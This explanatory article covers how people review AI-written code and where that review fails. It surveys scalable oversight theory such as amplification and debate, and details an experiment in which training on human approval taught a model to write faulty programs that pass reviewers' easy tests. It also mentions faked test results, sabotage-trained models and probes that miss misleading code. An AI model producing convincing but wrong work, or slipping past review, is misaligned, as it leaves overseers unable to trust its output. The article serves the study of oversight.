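# Auditing complex AI-generated code: how human reviewers check it, and where the checking fails

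## Code review, and why AI-written code strains it

In code review, someone other than the author reads and approves a change to a program before it enters the main codebase (the shared source code from which an organisation builds its software). Companies and open-source projects use it to find mistakes and to make sure that more than one person knows how each part of a system works. Until recently, people both wrote and reviewed the changes. A person is still supposed to do the review, but the author is now often a coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs commands and submits changes with little or no step-by-step direction.

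### One change, from request to merge

Take an invented online shop that charges £4.99 for delivery. Its owners decide that orders of £50 or more should go free. A coding agent edits the function that adds up the bill and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to put the change into the main codebase, with a title and a few sentences on its purpose. The reviewer sees the proposal as a diff, the lines that the change removes and adds:

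```diff
- shipping = 4.99
+ shipping = 0 if subtotal > 50 else 4.99
```

A server checks the change first. It builds the program, searches its text for known bad patterns, and runs the project's automated tests, which call a function with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These checks would catch a misspelt variable name, and they would catch a broken tax calculation if somebody had written a test for it. Suppose the shop has two delivery tests, one for an order of £20 and one for an order of £80. Both pass, but the code wrongly charges for delivery on an order of exactly £50, because the new line checks for "more than £50" where the owners asked for "£50 or more".

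A reviewer who knows the rule and reads the line carefully can catch that from the diff alone. Another fault lies outside the diff. The shop subtracts vouchers in a different file, after this function has run, so a customer with £55 of goods and a £10 voucher pays £45 and still gets free delivery. The owners may or may not be happy with that, but a reviewer can only raise the question if they already know about the vouchers or go and look.

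The reviewer then writes comments, the author (or the agent) revises, the tests run again, and an approval allows the merge. The change eventually reaches customers, and a cautious company releases it to a few of them first and watches for problems. This can limit the damage from faults the reviewer missed, but only after the faulty code is running.

Reviewers struggled with cases like the voucher long before agents wrote code. In a 2013 paper on modern code review, Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird reported that reviewers' main challenge was understanding the change. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite that finding when they call review "fundamentally a comprehension activity". They also cite a 2014 study of three open-source projects by Shane McIntosh and colleagues, in which participation in review predicted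 the number of defects found after release. This correlation may exist because well-run projects have both more discussion and fewer bugs.

At OpenAI, Maja Trębacz worked on an AI reviewer, a model that comments on code changes, and the team hired very experienced engineers to grade its comments. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says even these engineers found it very hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code was not theirs and they did not have to maintain it. She also says that more than once she thought a comment on her own old code was wrong, and learned only after an hour of digging that it was right.

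When a person wrote the code, a reviewer who doesn't understand a line can ask them what it is for. An engineer who submits an agent's change may not know. The agent will explain the line if asked, but its explanation is also AI output that someone has to check.

### How much code AI now writes

The three best-known figures come from the companies themselves or their executives, and the companies do not count the same thing.

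Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and that engineers approve it (Kanchwala, 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). The share was 25% in 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026).

Anthropic reported a higher and more recent figure in the filing for its stock-market listing, which stated that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. In May the company had put Claude's share of merged code at more than 80%. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a "contribution", which could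 be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also does not state how much of the code reaches production without human edits. The company acknowledges that outsiders have not verified several of its operating metrics, and it sells the coding agent that the figure makes look good.

OpenAI's figure is the least certain. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*, citing Business Insider, reports that OpenAI president Greg Brockman told a conference in spring 2026 that AI was writing roughly 80% of the company's code. That could mean AI writes 80% of the lines or plays some part in 80% of the coding work. The figure may also not be specific to OpenAI. JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* quotes him as saying that agentic tools went from writing 20% to 80% "of your code", which sounds like a remark about programmers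 in general.

Individual engineers report higher shares of AI-written code. Boris Cherny, who heads Anthropic's Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI wrote 100% of his code (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*). One engineer's figure does not show the share for a whole company, and the two are easy to confuse in news reports.

So the exact percentages deserve little weight. It is much harder to doubt that most new code at these companies now starts with a model, since all three claim it and the percentages they claim have risen together. These figures don't measure how closely anyone reads the code. Google says engineers approve it. Brockman added that OpenAI still makes sure a human is responsible for everything it merges, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026).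 But a person can approve a change and answer for it without understanding it, and some engineers now say openly that they no longer read the code.

Reviewers have reason to read AI-written code. OpenAI estimated in its autumn update to *Research acceleration*, its series on AI use among its own researchers, that agents working alone succeeded in October at 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. The rate was 25% for writing the code that serves its models to users. A failed task need not lead to a faulty merge, but a person or tool has to notice the failure first.

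### Too hard to judge, or too much to read

The research field that deals with this problem is called scalable oversight, and it develops methods to let people supervise AI work that they could not reliably judge unaided. Bodkin and colleagues cite two common definitions. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, defined the problem as how to use limited human oversight effectively in training AI models. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues defined it as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task".

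In the 2016 version of the problem, the supervisor is short of time but might otherwise find the work easy to judge. More time may not help in the 2022 version, because the supervisor lacks the skill to judge the work.

Code review can be hard because the code is difficult to judge or because there is too much of it. If a dozen lines let several processes write to the same memory at once, an expert can study them for a day and still not be certain that no rare ordering of events corrupts the data. Volume becomes the problem when four hundred changes arrive on the same afternoon, each simple enough for any competent reviewer to judge, but too many for one person to check. Extra reviewers or a well-chosen sample would ease the volume problem, but adding reviewers helps little when none of them can tell whether the code is right.

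Bodkin and colleagues think the quantity of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI writes code that experts cannot follow, and they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to such quantities. The most dramatic supporting figure comes from Anthropic, which reports in its filing that the code contributed per engineer per day in the three months to the end of September 2026 was more than 45 times the 2024 average. An engineer who spent twenty minutes a day reading a colleague's output in 2024 would now need fifteen hours at the same pace.

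That sum exaggerates somewhat. Lines of code are a poor measure of decisions, and generated code can include a lot of repetitive material that needs only a glance. Growth is also far smaller outside the laboratories. Bodkin and colleagues examined about 2,100 open-source repositories connected with AI and found that the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Nearly three times as much code is still a lot for the same reviewers to read, and in the same data human reviewers left fewer comments per line. But the paper measures volume and not difficulty, so the claim about which of the two arrives first rests on argument.

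The two problems also make each other worse, which is probably why people treat them as one. The voucher fault was easy to catch for a reviewer who knew the other file. If nobody on the team has properly read the last thousand changes, nobody knows that file, and the same change becomes hard to review. Trębacz finds a similar risk scarier than plain bugs, namely that people produce so much code that they stop understanding what is happening, and subtle failures go undetected. For her, scalable oversight means that the human ability to verify code must grow as fast as the AI ability to produce it, and she expects both the amount of code and the capability of the AI producing it to outgrow human attention.

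### Approval as a training signal and as a gate

Bugs are an old problem, and software companies have ways of managing them. Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, have a further interest in code review because human approval serves two purposes over a model's lifetime.

Human review shapes the model in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or score a model's outputs. Developers fit a second model to predict those scores, then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted scores. If raters keep approving delivery code with the £50 mistake in it, training rewards the mistake. More generally, the model learns to write what raters accept, which is correct code only to the extent that raters can tell correct code from incorrect code. A model's scores could therefore rise because its code looks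 more convincing, even if the code is no more often correct.

Approval is also the last point at which a person can stop code before it runs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) write in the blog post *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI-written code may introduce severe bugs and vulnerabilities "accidentally or intentionally". Bodkin and colleagues list behaviour that a careless approver could let through, including half-finished implementations, faked test results and attempts to get around system controls. At an AI laboratory, the code may be part of the system that trains the next model. A flaw in that code can pass into the trained model, where it may be impossible to detect and fixing it requires retraining.

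A check built for one of these jobs can work badly for the other. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues want the automated checks used in training to catch as many potential mistakes as possible, and they tolerate false alarms because no engineer has to read them. Those checks can also use extra information about what the task required. A deployed AI reviewer has to infer what the developer wanted from an incomplete description, and engineers will switch it off if it raises too many false alarms. The OpenAI team therefore trains its deployed reviewer as a separate task, and warns that a single verifier for both settings "risks failure in both".

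### Counting a reviewer's mistakes

Suppose that a reviewer goes through 100 changes, of which 20 contain a real fault. The numbers are invented.

| | Reviewer reports a fault | Reviewer approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 12 (faults found) | 8 (wrong approvals) | 20 |
| Sound changes | 6 (false alarms) | 74 (correct approvals) | 80 |
| Total | 18 | 82 | 100 |

A reviewer makes a *wrong approval* by accepting faulty code, and raises a *false alarm* by reporting a fault that does not exist or does not matter. *Recall* is the share of real faults that the reviewer finds, here 12 out of 20, or 60%. *Precision* is the share of reported faults that are real, here 12 out of 18, or 67%.

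The reviewer's overall accuracy is 86%, but a reviewer who approved everything unread would score 80%. The 8 wrong approvals are 40% of the faulty changes but only about 10% of the approved ones, so the rate of wrong approval depends on which group is the denominator. With 45 times as many changes, the same proportion of faulty changes and the same recall, wrong approvals would rise from 8 to 360.

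Recall and precision usually pull against each other. When OpenAI's team told a model to report every possible issue, recall rose and precision fell; when they told it to report only serious and certain bugs, the reverse happened. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues give a rule for when a comment is worth making, based on its expected value:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

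At the precision given in the table, two comments in three are correct. If a comment takes ten minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another fifteen, a comment that would save two hours of later repair when correct saves 80 − 10 − 5 = 65 minutes on average. A comment that would save only five minutes, because it concerns a typing error in a private notebook, loses nearly twelve minutes on average, so the reviewer does better not to make it. For this reason, the team gave up some recall in exchange for precision. That choice leads to more wrong approvals wherever engineers take the reviewer's silence as a sign that the code is fine.

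The term "false positive" is best avoided because researchers use it for two different errors. Those who treat review as a search for bugs count a reported bug as the positive result, so their false positives are false alarms, such as the 6 in the table. Those who treat it as a judgement of correctness count an approval as the positive result, so their false positives are the 8 faulty changes that were approved. A reported fall in false positives may therefore mean that reviewers wasted less time on false alarms or that they approved fewer faulty changes, depending on the paper's definition.

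## Theory: how a weaker judge could check stronger work

Scalable oversight depends on work being easier to check than to produce. Splitting a very large number into its prime factors can be impractical for any ordinary computer, but anyone given the factors can check them by multiplying. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems need, classifies problems by how hard they are to solve and to check. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time if someone supplies the right evidence.

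*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) likens P to tasks that people can do themselves and NP to tasks that they can only judge. Few people could work out how to move a simulated robot's joints to make it do a backflip, but almost anyone can tell whether it did one.

### What a single run can settle

For code, the size of the gap depends on the claim. The claim "this program is faulty" can be supported by the kind of evidence that NP requires. In the invented shop, that evidence is an order for exactly £50. Finding this order may take skill or luck, but anyone can then run the program on it once and see the £4.99 delivery charge.

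"This program is correct" is a claim about every input, so no single run can establish it. A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need 585 years to try them all. A formal proof can cover every input, but it shows only that the program does what somebody wrote down as required.

Even when a run fails, only someone who knows what the output should have been can tell. Running the voucher order shows that delivery is free, but not whether the owners wanted it to be.

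An AI system that points out flaws would help, but Irving and colleagues note that a reported flaw may also be too hard for a person to judge. The report can be mistaken, and so can an objection to it. The engineers who struggled to grade OpenAI's AI reviewer on unfamiliar code had this problem. The theoretical proposals are different ways to end the chain of reports and objections at a point where a person can decide.

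### Splitting the question

One approach is to divide a question until each piece is easy. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call their version iterated amplification. It begins with a human expert and an untrained model, and four processes run side by side:

1. The expert takes a question, puts a series of smaller questions to the model, and combines its replies into an answer.
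2. A second model learns to imitate the expert's part (which subquestions to ask and how to combine the replies), so that the expert need not handle every example.
3. The imitator, with the main model still answering the subquestions, works through many more questions.
4. The main model trains on the results until it can give similar answers directly.

At first the main model's replies are useless, so the expert can answer only what a person could answer alone. Once the model has learned those answers, the expert can use it to answer the subquestions of slightly harder questions, and the process repeats with harder ones. Splitting each question into five subquestions, six levels deep, would produce 15,625 small questions at the lowest level. If all goes well, the trained model approximates the conclusion that a team large enough to answer them all would reach.

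For the delivery change, the expert might ask which other files change the bill after this function runs, and whether any test covers an order of exactly £50. Each answer depends on a small part of the codebase, so the expert doesn't have to read all of it. That could help with the volume of code as well as its difficulty. But if the expert doesn't think to ask about later changes to the bill, the voucher problem may never come up.

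Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned them almost as quickly as one trained on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of example decompositions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. However, the expert was a hand-written algorithm, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the experiments did not test whether people can split real tasks in this way.

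The trained model may also reach its answers in a very different way from the expert, so the subquestions don't give a reviewer a record of its reasoning. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a variant in which a human with access to the model also inspects the model itself as it changes during training.

Recursive reward modelling, which Jan Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies a similar idea to RLHF. Developers train helper models on narrow jobs that a person can rate unaided. One helper might search for inputs that make a program fail, which a person can check by running the program. People then use the helpers to rate work that they could not rate alone, and those ratings train a more capable model, which can in turn help people evaluate harder work. In the amplification experiments the model learned to copy the assisted expert's answers,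 whereas here it learns to produce work that the assisted expert rates highly. The scheme requires each helper's job to be easier than the job it helps people evaluate. A helper's mistakes can also affect later models. If the helper never tries malformed dates, people will give high ratings to code that mishandles them, and the next model will be trained on those ratings.

### Setting two models against each other

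In both of those schemes, the AI assistants work on the judge's side. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed, two models compete to convince the judge. Each commits to an answer, then they take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and a human decides which gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum, and training rewards wins. After training, the model can answer without a debate.

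Suppose Alice says the delivery change is safe to merge. Bob replies that a customer with a voucher could pay less than £50 and still get free delivery. Alice answers that the owners' written policy counts the value of the goods before vouchers. If Bob has no reply, the judge only needs to read one sentence of the policy. The judge might never have heard of the voucher if Bob hadn't raised it, and might then have blocked a sound change if Alice hadn't answered him.

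The full case for or against a change includes every possible point and counterpoint, far more than anyone could read. A debate follows a single path through it. The judge can infer something about the rest from that path only if both debaters chose their best available move at every turn. For example, Bob's silence about security is reassuring only if he would have found a hole had there been one. The approach rests on the claim that it is harder to lie in a debate than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues state openly and regard as an empirical matter.

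Their main theoretical result concerns how far debate could extend a judge's abilities. They replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and ask which questions it can decide as the debate gets longer.

| Statements before the verdict | What the judge can decide | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions it can answer directly | P |
| One, from Alice | Whether there is evidence that passes its check | NP |
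| Two, from Alice and then Bob | Whether Alice has evidence that survives every reply | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Whether Alice can always win, whatever Bob says | PSPACE |

PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. One example of a PSPACE problem is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. A novice can't tell whether a professional's move was good, but can count the score after two professionals have played the game out.

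The theorem assumes optimal play, which for the hardest problems in PSPACE would require debaters with practically unlimited computing power. It also assumes a judge who applies the rule without error. Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem also doesn't show that people can judge real debates well, so researchers have had to test that by experiment.

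### Halving a disputed run

The same paper contains a protocol for long computations that applies well to programs. Suppose a program takes 1,048,576 steps (2²⁰) to process a named file of orders. Alice says the final total is £18,204.50, and Bob says it isn't. The judge doesn't want to follow a million steps by hand.

Alice must first state the values of all the program's variables at the halfway point. If those values are wrong, the first half contains an error. If they are right, a wrong total must come from an error in the second half. Bob says which half he disputes, Alice states the values at the middle of that half, and they continue. The table shows a case where the error is at step 700,001.

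| Round | Alice gives the values after step | Bob says they are | Steps still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | right | 524,288 |
| 2 | 786,432 | wrong | 262,144 |
| 3 | 655,360 | right | 131,072 |
| 10 | 699,392 | right | 1,024 |
| 20 | 700,001 | wrong | 1 |

After 20 rounds, the debaters agree on everything up to step 700,000 and disagree about the next step, which might be a single addition. The judge does the addition. If Alice has told the truth throughout, every step Bob could pick will be correct, so he can't win. If her total is wrong, Bob can always narrow the dispute to a step that is incorrect.

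This is a pointless way to check that total, because the judge could run the program on the same file and have the answer in well under a second. Halving would save work only when the judge can't repeat the computation, either because it is too long or because some steps are human judgements. The protocol also requires a deterministic program, one that does the same thing each time it runs on the same input. That rules out many programs whose processes share memory, which are among the hardest to review.

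If the program has an exact written specification, Alice can also claim that the program meets it on every input. Bob then names an input on which it fails, and the two of them repeatedly halve that run until they disagree about a single step. This works only if Bob can find such an input.

Most of what reviewers argue about can't be settled by halving a program's run. The voucher question is about what the owners want, and the program may have executed every step exactly as written. Debaters can examine the run of a known attack, but there is no such run for the claim that no attack exists, and someone must still decide what counts as a breach. Whether the next programmer will understand the design is a prediction about people. Debaters can still argue about all of these questions, but the argument will end in a judgement call, which the judge may get wrong.

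### Arguments that nobody can refute

Bob wins the halving game because he can run the program himself and see which half contains the error. If he could only guess, his chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million.

This is roughly what happens in the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. A dishonest debater builds a long argument that contains a flaw. The opponent may have good reason to think the conclusion is false but be unable to find the flaw, and the dishonest debater may not know where it is either. To the judge, this looks just like a sound argument to which the opponent has run out of objections. So refuting a false argument can be harder than making one, even when the debaters are equally capable.

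Suppose Alice argues that a file parser, which reads files from strangers, is safe because each of its 99 functions is safe. Bob has seen similar parsers broken many times and doubts her conclusion. He can't say which function is at fault, and a random guess has a 1 in 99 chance of being right.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras, in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), proved that in some settings the debater with the correct answer keeps the advantage even when both have limited computing time. But the debaters must be able to carry out the computation in dispute. Li, Xun and colleagues, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), calculate that if debaters use the doubly-efficient protocol on a claim with nested subclaims, the judge needs only one human judgement, but the debaters' work grows with the size of the whole tree of subclaims, which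 is usually too much.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to the problem in 2025 with prover-estimator debate, in which Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, Bob gives a probability for each, and Alice must pick one and say whether his probability is too high or too low. Bob could give each of the parser's 99 functions a 99% chance of being safe. If the functions are independent, the chance that all of them are safe is only 37%, so Bob has expressed doubt about the parser as a whole.

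In the same example, raising each of Bob's estimates from 99% to 100% changes the verdict on the parser from probably unsafe to certainly safe. No judge could reliably tell those estimates apart, so the method stops working here. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require stable arguments, in which small errors about the parts cannot change the overall conclusion. According to Li and colleagues, the guarantee also holds only on average over many questions, so debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. And Bob has a winning reply to each of Alice's dishonest strategies, but he may need a different one each time.

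Li and colleagues propose a protocol that removes both weaknesses for the same class of stable arguments. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can either win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, or choose a subclaim at random, using probabilities he can calculate from the argument's structure. They repeat this until a human judges one small claim. Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, and his method works on each individual question, whatever strategy Alice uses.

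In their example, a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66, and Bob has about a one in four chance of finding an error by checking one of them at random. If she had said 50, a single wrong paper could make the claim false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

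Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity (ρ). At each level, Bob's chance of picking a false subclaim is at least 1/ρ. In this example ρ is about 4, but it would be 99 if all 99 subclaims had to hold. Over d levels, his chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρᵈ per debate. With three levels and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64. At that rate, 191 debates, each ending in one human judgement, would cut the chance of a wrong approval to 5%. By comparison, the full tree contains 970,299 small claims. The paper also proves that no protocol can do fundamentally better if its only information about human judgement comes from requesting one judgement at a time.

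This is discouraging for code, which usually needs every part to be correct. The parser is safe only if all 99 functions are, so ρ = 99, and random picks are no better than reading everything. By this measure, code that tolerates faults takes less work to check. Suppose a system stays safe as long as any two of its three barriers work, and Alice says that all three do. If the system is in fact unsafe, at least two barriers have failed, so a random pick has at least a two in three chance of finding one. If all three barriers had to work, the chance could be as low as one in three.

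### Learning what the judge accepts

In the proofs so far, the debaters know how the judge will rule, but a model in training has to learn this from the judge's verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem and finds that opposition between the debaters can hinder the learning.

In one of the paper's constructed examples, the debater who proposes answers loses fewer than two debates on average, however many it holds, yet its answer is wrong in at least a quarter of all rounds on average. It sometimes starts with a wrong answer, and its opponent never makes the objection that would expose the error. The usual training objective, which minimises losses in the worst case, doesn't discourage this behaviour in the opponent. The paper fixes this with an objective that penalises the opponent only for debates it could have won,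 but that isn't always enough. In another example, opposed debaters can be wrong half the time, while debaters who cooperate to learn the judge's rule make at most one mistake.

These are tiny problems constructed for the proof, and they don't show that real debate training behaves this way. The result about judging errors is more general and more worrying for code review. In standard models of learning from feedback, a few wrong labels cause about the same number of extra mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that in debate the damage can multiply. On some problems, if the learner would make d mistakes with a perfect judge, k wrong verdicts lead to a number of mistakes proportional to k times d. A judge who is wrong in 1% of debates may therefore train a model that is wrong much more often.

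A debate may do harm even when it ends in a correct verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out that a debater can usually choose among many honest ways to win, and may do so for its own reasons. For example, a debater might have two accurate accounts of why a code change is unsafe, and its choice between them could determine which team the reviewer blames.

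### When the reviewer makes mistakes

In practice, a reviewer usually faces one model defending its own work. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analyse this case in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allowing for mistakes by the reviewer. The reviewer chooses something to check, the model supplies the details, and the reviewer checks them. The reviewer rejects the work if any check fails. How much evidence a passed check adds depends on how likely it was to expose a false claim and how reliably the reviewer carries it out. The reviewer accepts once the evidence crosses a preset threshold. If the assumed error rates are right, the chance of a wrong approval stays below the chosen limit, however cleverly the model responds.

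Their running example is a conference schedule that must satisfy a list of requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two places at once. Suppose there are 100 requirements, the schedule breaks one of them, and the reviewer draws requirements at random and checks each correctly 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the reviewer needs more than 300 passed checks to keep wrong approvals below 5% (the formula gives 332). Going through the list twice would take 200 checks and miss the fault about 1% of the time, if the reviewer's errors on the two passes are independent. Random checks are a poor way to find one fault in a list where every item must be right, for the same reason that Bob couldn't save any work on the parser.

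They do much better when one error affects many possible checks. To test whether a large matrix C is the product of A and B, a reviewer can multiply both sides of the equation C = AB by a random vector of zeros and ones and compare the results. Each check reveals an error anywhere in C at least half the time. With five such checks, and assumed figures for human reliability, Zhang and colleagues bound the chance of wrong approval at 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for a person who multiplies the matrices in full. The advantage depends on those assumptions. When they halve the assumed mental load of the full multiplication, that method also meets the 5% target.

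More checking also makes it harder for good work to pass, because one slip can cause the reviewer to reject a sound claim. At 90% reliability per check, the guaranteed chance that a true claim survives falls below half after seven checks. The real chance may be higher, since a botched check can still come out as a pass. To guarantee that a sound 100-item schedule passes nine times in ten, the reviewer could make no more than about one slip in 2,800 checks.

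In the debate proofs, by contrast, the human judge cannot be wrong, because the theory defines the right answer as whatever the human judges it to be. The theory can also treat human judgement as requiring little work. Holland and colleagues restate a version of doubly-efficient debate for computations with random steps, in which the judge resolves one disputed step by taking a fixed number of samples. For a computation of modest sensitivity, their formula gives about 20 million samples, and if the step is a human judgement, each sample is another judgement. A practical version might need far fewer, but the proof does not cover it.

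Negative results apply to people more easily than positive ones. If a perfect judge needs a certain number of answers to find a flaw, a judge who makes mistakes will need at least as many. A reviewer who knows where bugs of a certain kind tend to be is an exception, because the lower bound that Li and colleagues prove assumes a checker without this knowledge. A positive result applies to a human reviewer only if someone has measured how often that person makes mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether people can reliably carry out the checks in their paper. Their guarantees also don't cover claims about how a program behaves on every input, which include much of what a code reviewer would like to know.

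The guarantee needs a success rate that holds at every point in the review, including late in the day and when the model presents accurate evidence in a confusing way, so an average from an experiment wouldn't be enough either. As the reviewer tires, each passed check is weaker evidence, and the review needs more checks. In the schedule example, a perfect reviewer needs 299 checks, while a tired reviewer needs 332 if they are 90% reliable and 373 if they are 80% reliable.

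## Experiments on people who review code unaided

The proofs about human checking require a figure for how often a reviewer is wrong. A project's records can't supply it, because they don't include faults that nobody noticed. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 study of open-source projects by Moritz Beller and colleagues. In that study, most of the changes that resulted from review improved structure or documentation, and a minority fixed faults in what the code did. Those projects may have had few such faults, or their reviewers may have missed many. To tell which, researchers need code whose faults are known to them but not to the reviewers.

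In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people review AI-written programs unaided. The reviewers wrongly approved 29.6% of the faulty programs at first, and the same reviewers wrongly approved 47.9% after the researchers had trained the model further. A reviewer's performance can therefore depend heavily on how developers trained the model that wrote the code. The experiment included no human-written programs, so it can't show whether people review AI code any worse than human code.

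### Training a model to pass easy tests

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human approval teaches a model to write code that only looks right. They used problems from APPS, a collection of programming puzzles, each with a full written description and a set of tests, 34 on average. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test. The programs were written by DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which the researchers had first trained to imitate correct solutions. This model was far weaker than the coding agents of 2026, so the experiment must now be read as historical.

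Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train the model on, so they based a substitute for them on how their reviewers worked. In a pilot, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. The researchers therefore rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, meaning the two that the original model's programs passed most often.

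Whether a program passed two easy tests predicted reviewers' verdicts better than whether it was correct. This crude rule had a correlation of 0.59 with the verdicts, where 1 would be perfect agreement, compared with 0.49 for true correctness. The correlation between one human reviewer and another was only 0.63.

Under such a reward, the online shop's faulty delivery change would score as high as a correct one, because the faulty one also passes both of the shop's tests.

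The reviewers were ten students of computer science or electronic engineering, all experienced in Python. Wen and colleagues had hired twenty and dropped those who cheated or worked carelessly in a trial round. Each reviewer had up to ten minutes per program, could run it on their own inputs, and didn't know whether it came from the model before or after the extra training. They rated each program on a five-point scale from certainly wrong to certainly correct, and only the top two points counted as approval. A verdict given with certainty earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong.

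After training, the reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share of correct programs barely changed. The researchers ran a parallel experiment on questions about long stories, with 35 other reviewers and two different rewards. The table includes this experiment because a later dispute depends on it.

| Task | Wrong verdicts before | Wrong verdicts after | Wrong approvals before | Wrong approvals after |
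|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Stories, reward fitted to this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward fitted to general chatbot ratings | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |

By the end, the programmers were doing only slightly better than chance, which would give 50% wrong verdicts. Wen and colleagues calculated wrong approvals only on problems that both versions of the model had failed, so harder problems don't explain why the later version fooled people more often. In a batch of 20 faulty programs, the change would raise wrong approvals from about 6 to nearly 10.

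The 47.9% figure includes only the faulty programs that reviewers approved. An answer of "unsure" counted as not approving, so reviewers identified at most 52% of the faulty programs as faulty, and probably fewer.

After the training, the reviewers spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't stopped trying. Nine of the ten made more mistakes than before, although with so few people the result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049). Most of the additional wrong approvals came from reviewers who were fairly sure, but not certain, that the program was correct.

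### How the faulty programs got through

Faulty programs from the original model typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, while those from the trained model could pass all three to five of the reviewer's tests. In one case, a reviewer wrote four tests, saw the program pass them all, and said it was certainly correct, but it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests for that problem.

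A passed test is evidence that a program is sound only if a faulty program would probably have failed it. Suppose half of all programs are faulty and sound ones always pass the reviewer's tests. If nine in ten faulty programs fail, a program that passes is sound 91% of the time. If only half of the faulty programs fail, that figure drops to 67%, though the reviewer has done the same work and seen the same results. Faulty programs can pass without any intent to deceive on the model's part, because training rewarded programs that handle simple inputs, and those are the inputs reviewers try.

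The trained model's faulty programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled loops and conditions. Wen and colleagues describe two faulty programs for the same problem. The original model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests, and its reviewer rejected it because the clear layout made a missing condition easy to spot. The trained model's program passed only 32.6%, but its reviewer, unable to follow the logic, wrote three tests and approved the program when it passed them.

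Finally, the trained model made fewer of the mistakes that programmers look for first. Many reviewers began by looking for code that reads past the end of a list. In one puzzle, the program had to determine whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The original model's program checked the banknotes held by the two people in front, which fails at the head of the queue, where there aren't two people in front. Reviewers easily spotted this error. The trained model's program first checked whether those people existed. It was still wrong, but it passed the five tests the reviewer wrote.

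Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model with a reward only for programs that passed every test, so the ten reviewers' habits had no influence on the reward. On a sample of 160 problems, this version wrote correct programs more often, wrong approvals rose much less than with the easy-test reward, and the reviewers' confidence matched the truth more closely. This is the paper's most useful result for anyone training a coding model, because it traces the problem to the reward rather than to reinforcement learning itself. Developers who can run thorough tests during training can avoid much of the problem, but not for qualities that no test covers, such as readability.

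Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In earlier work, a probe had identified faulty code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to sabotage its programs. A similar probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model.

### Errors in the training code

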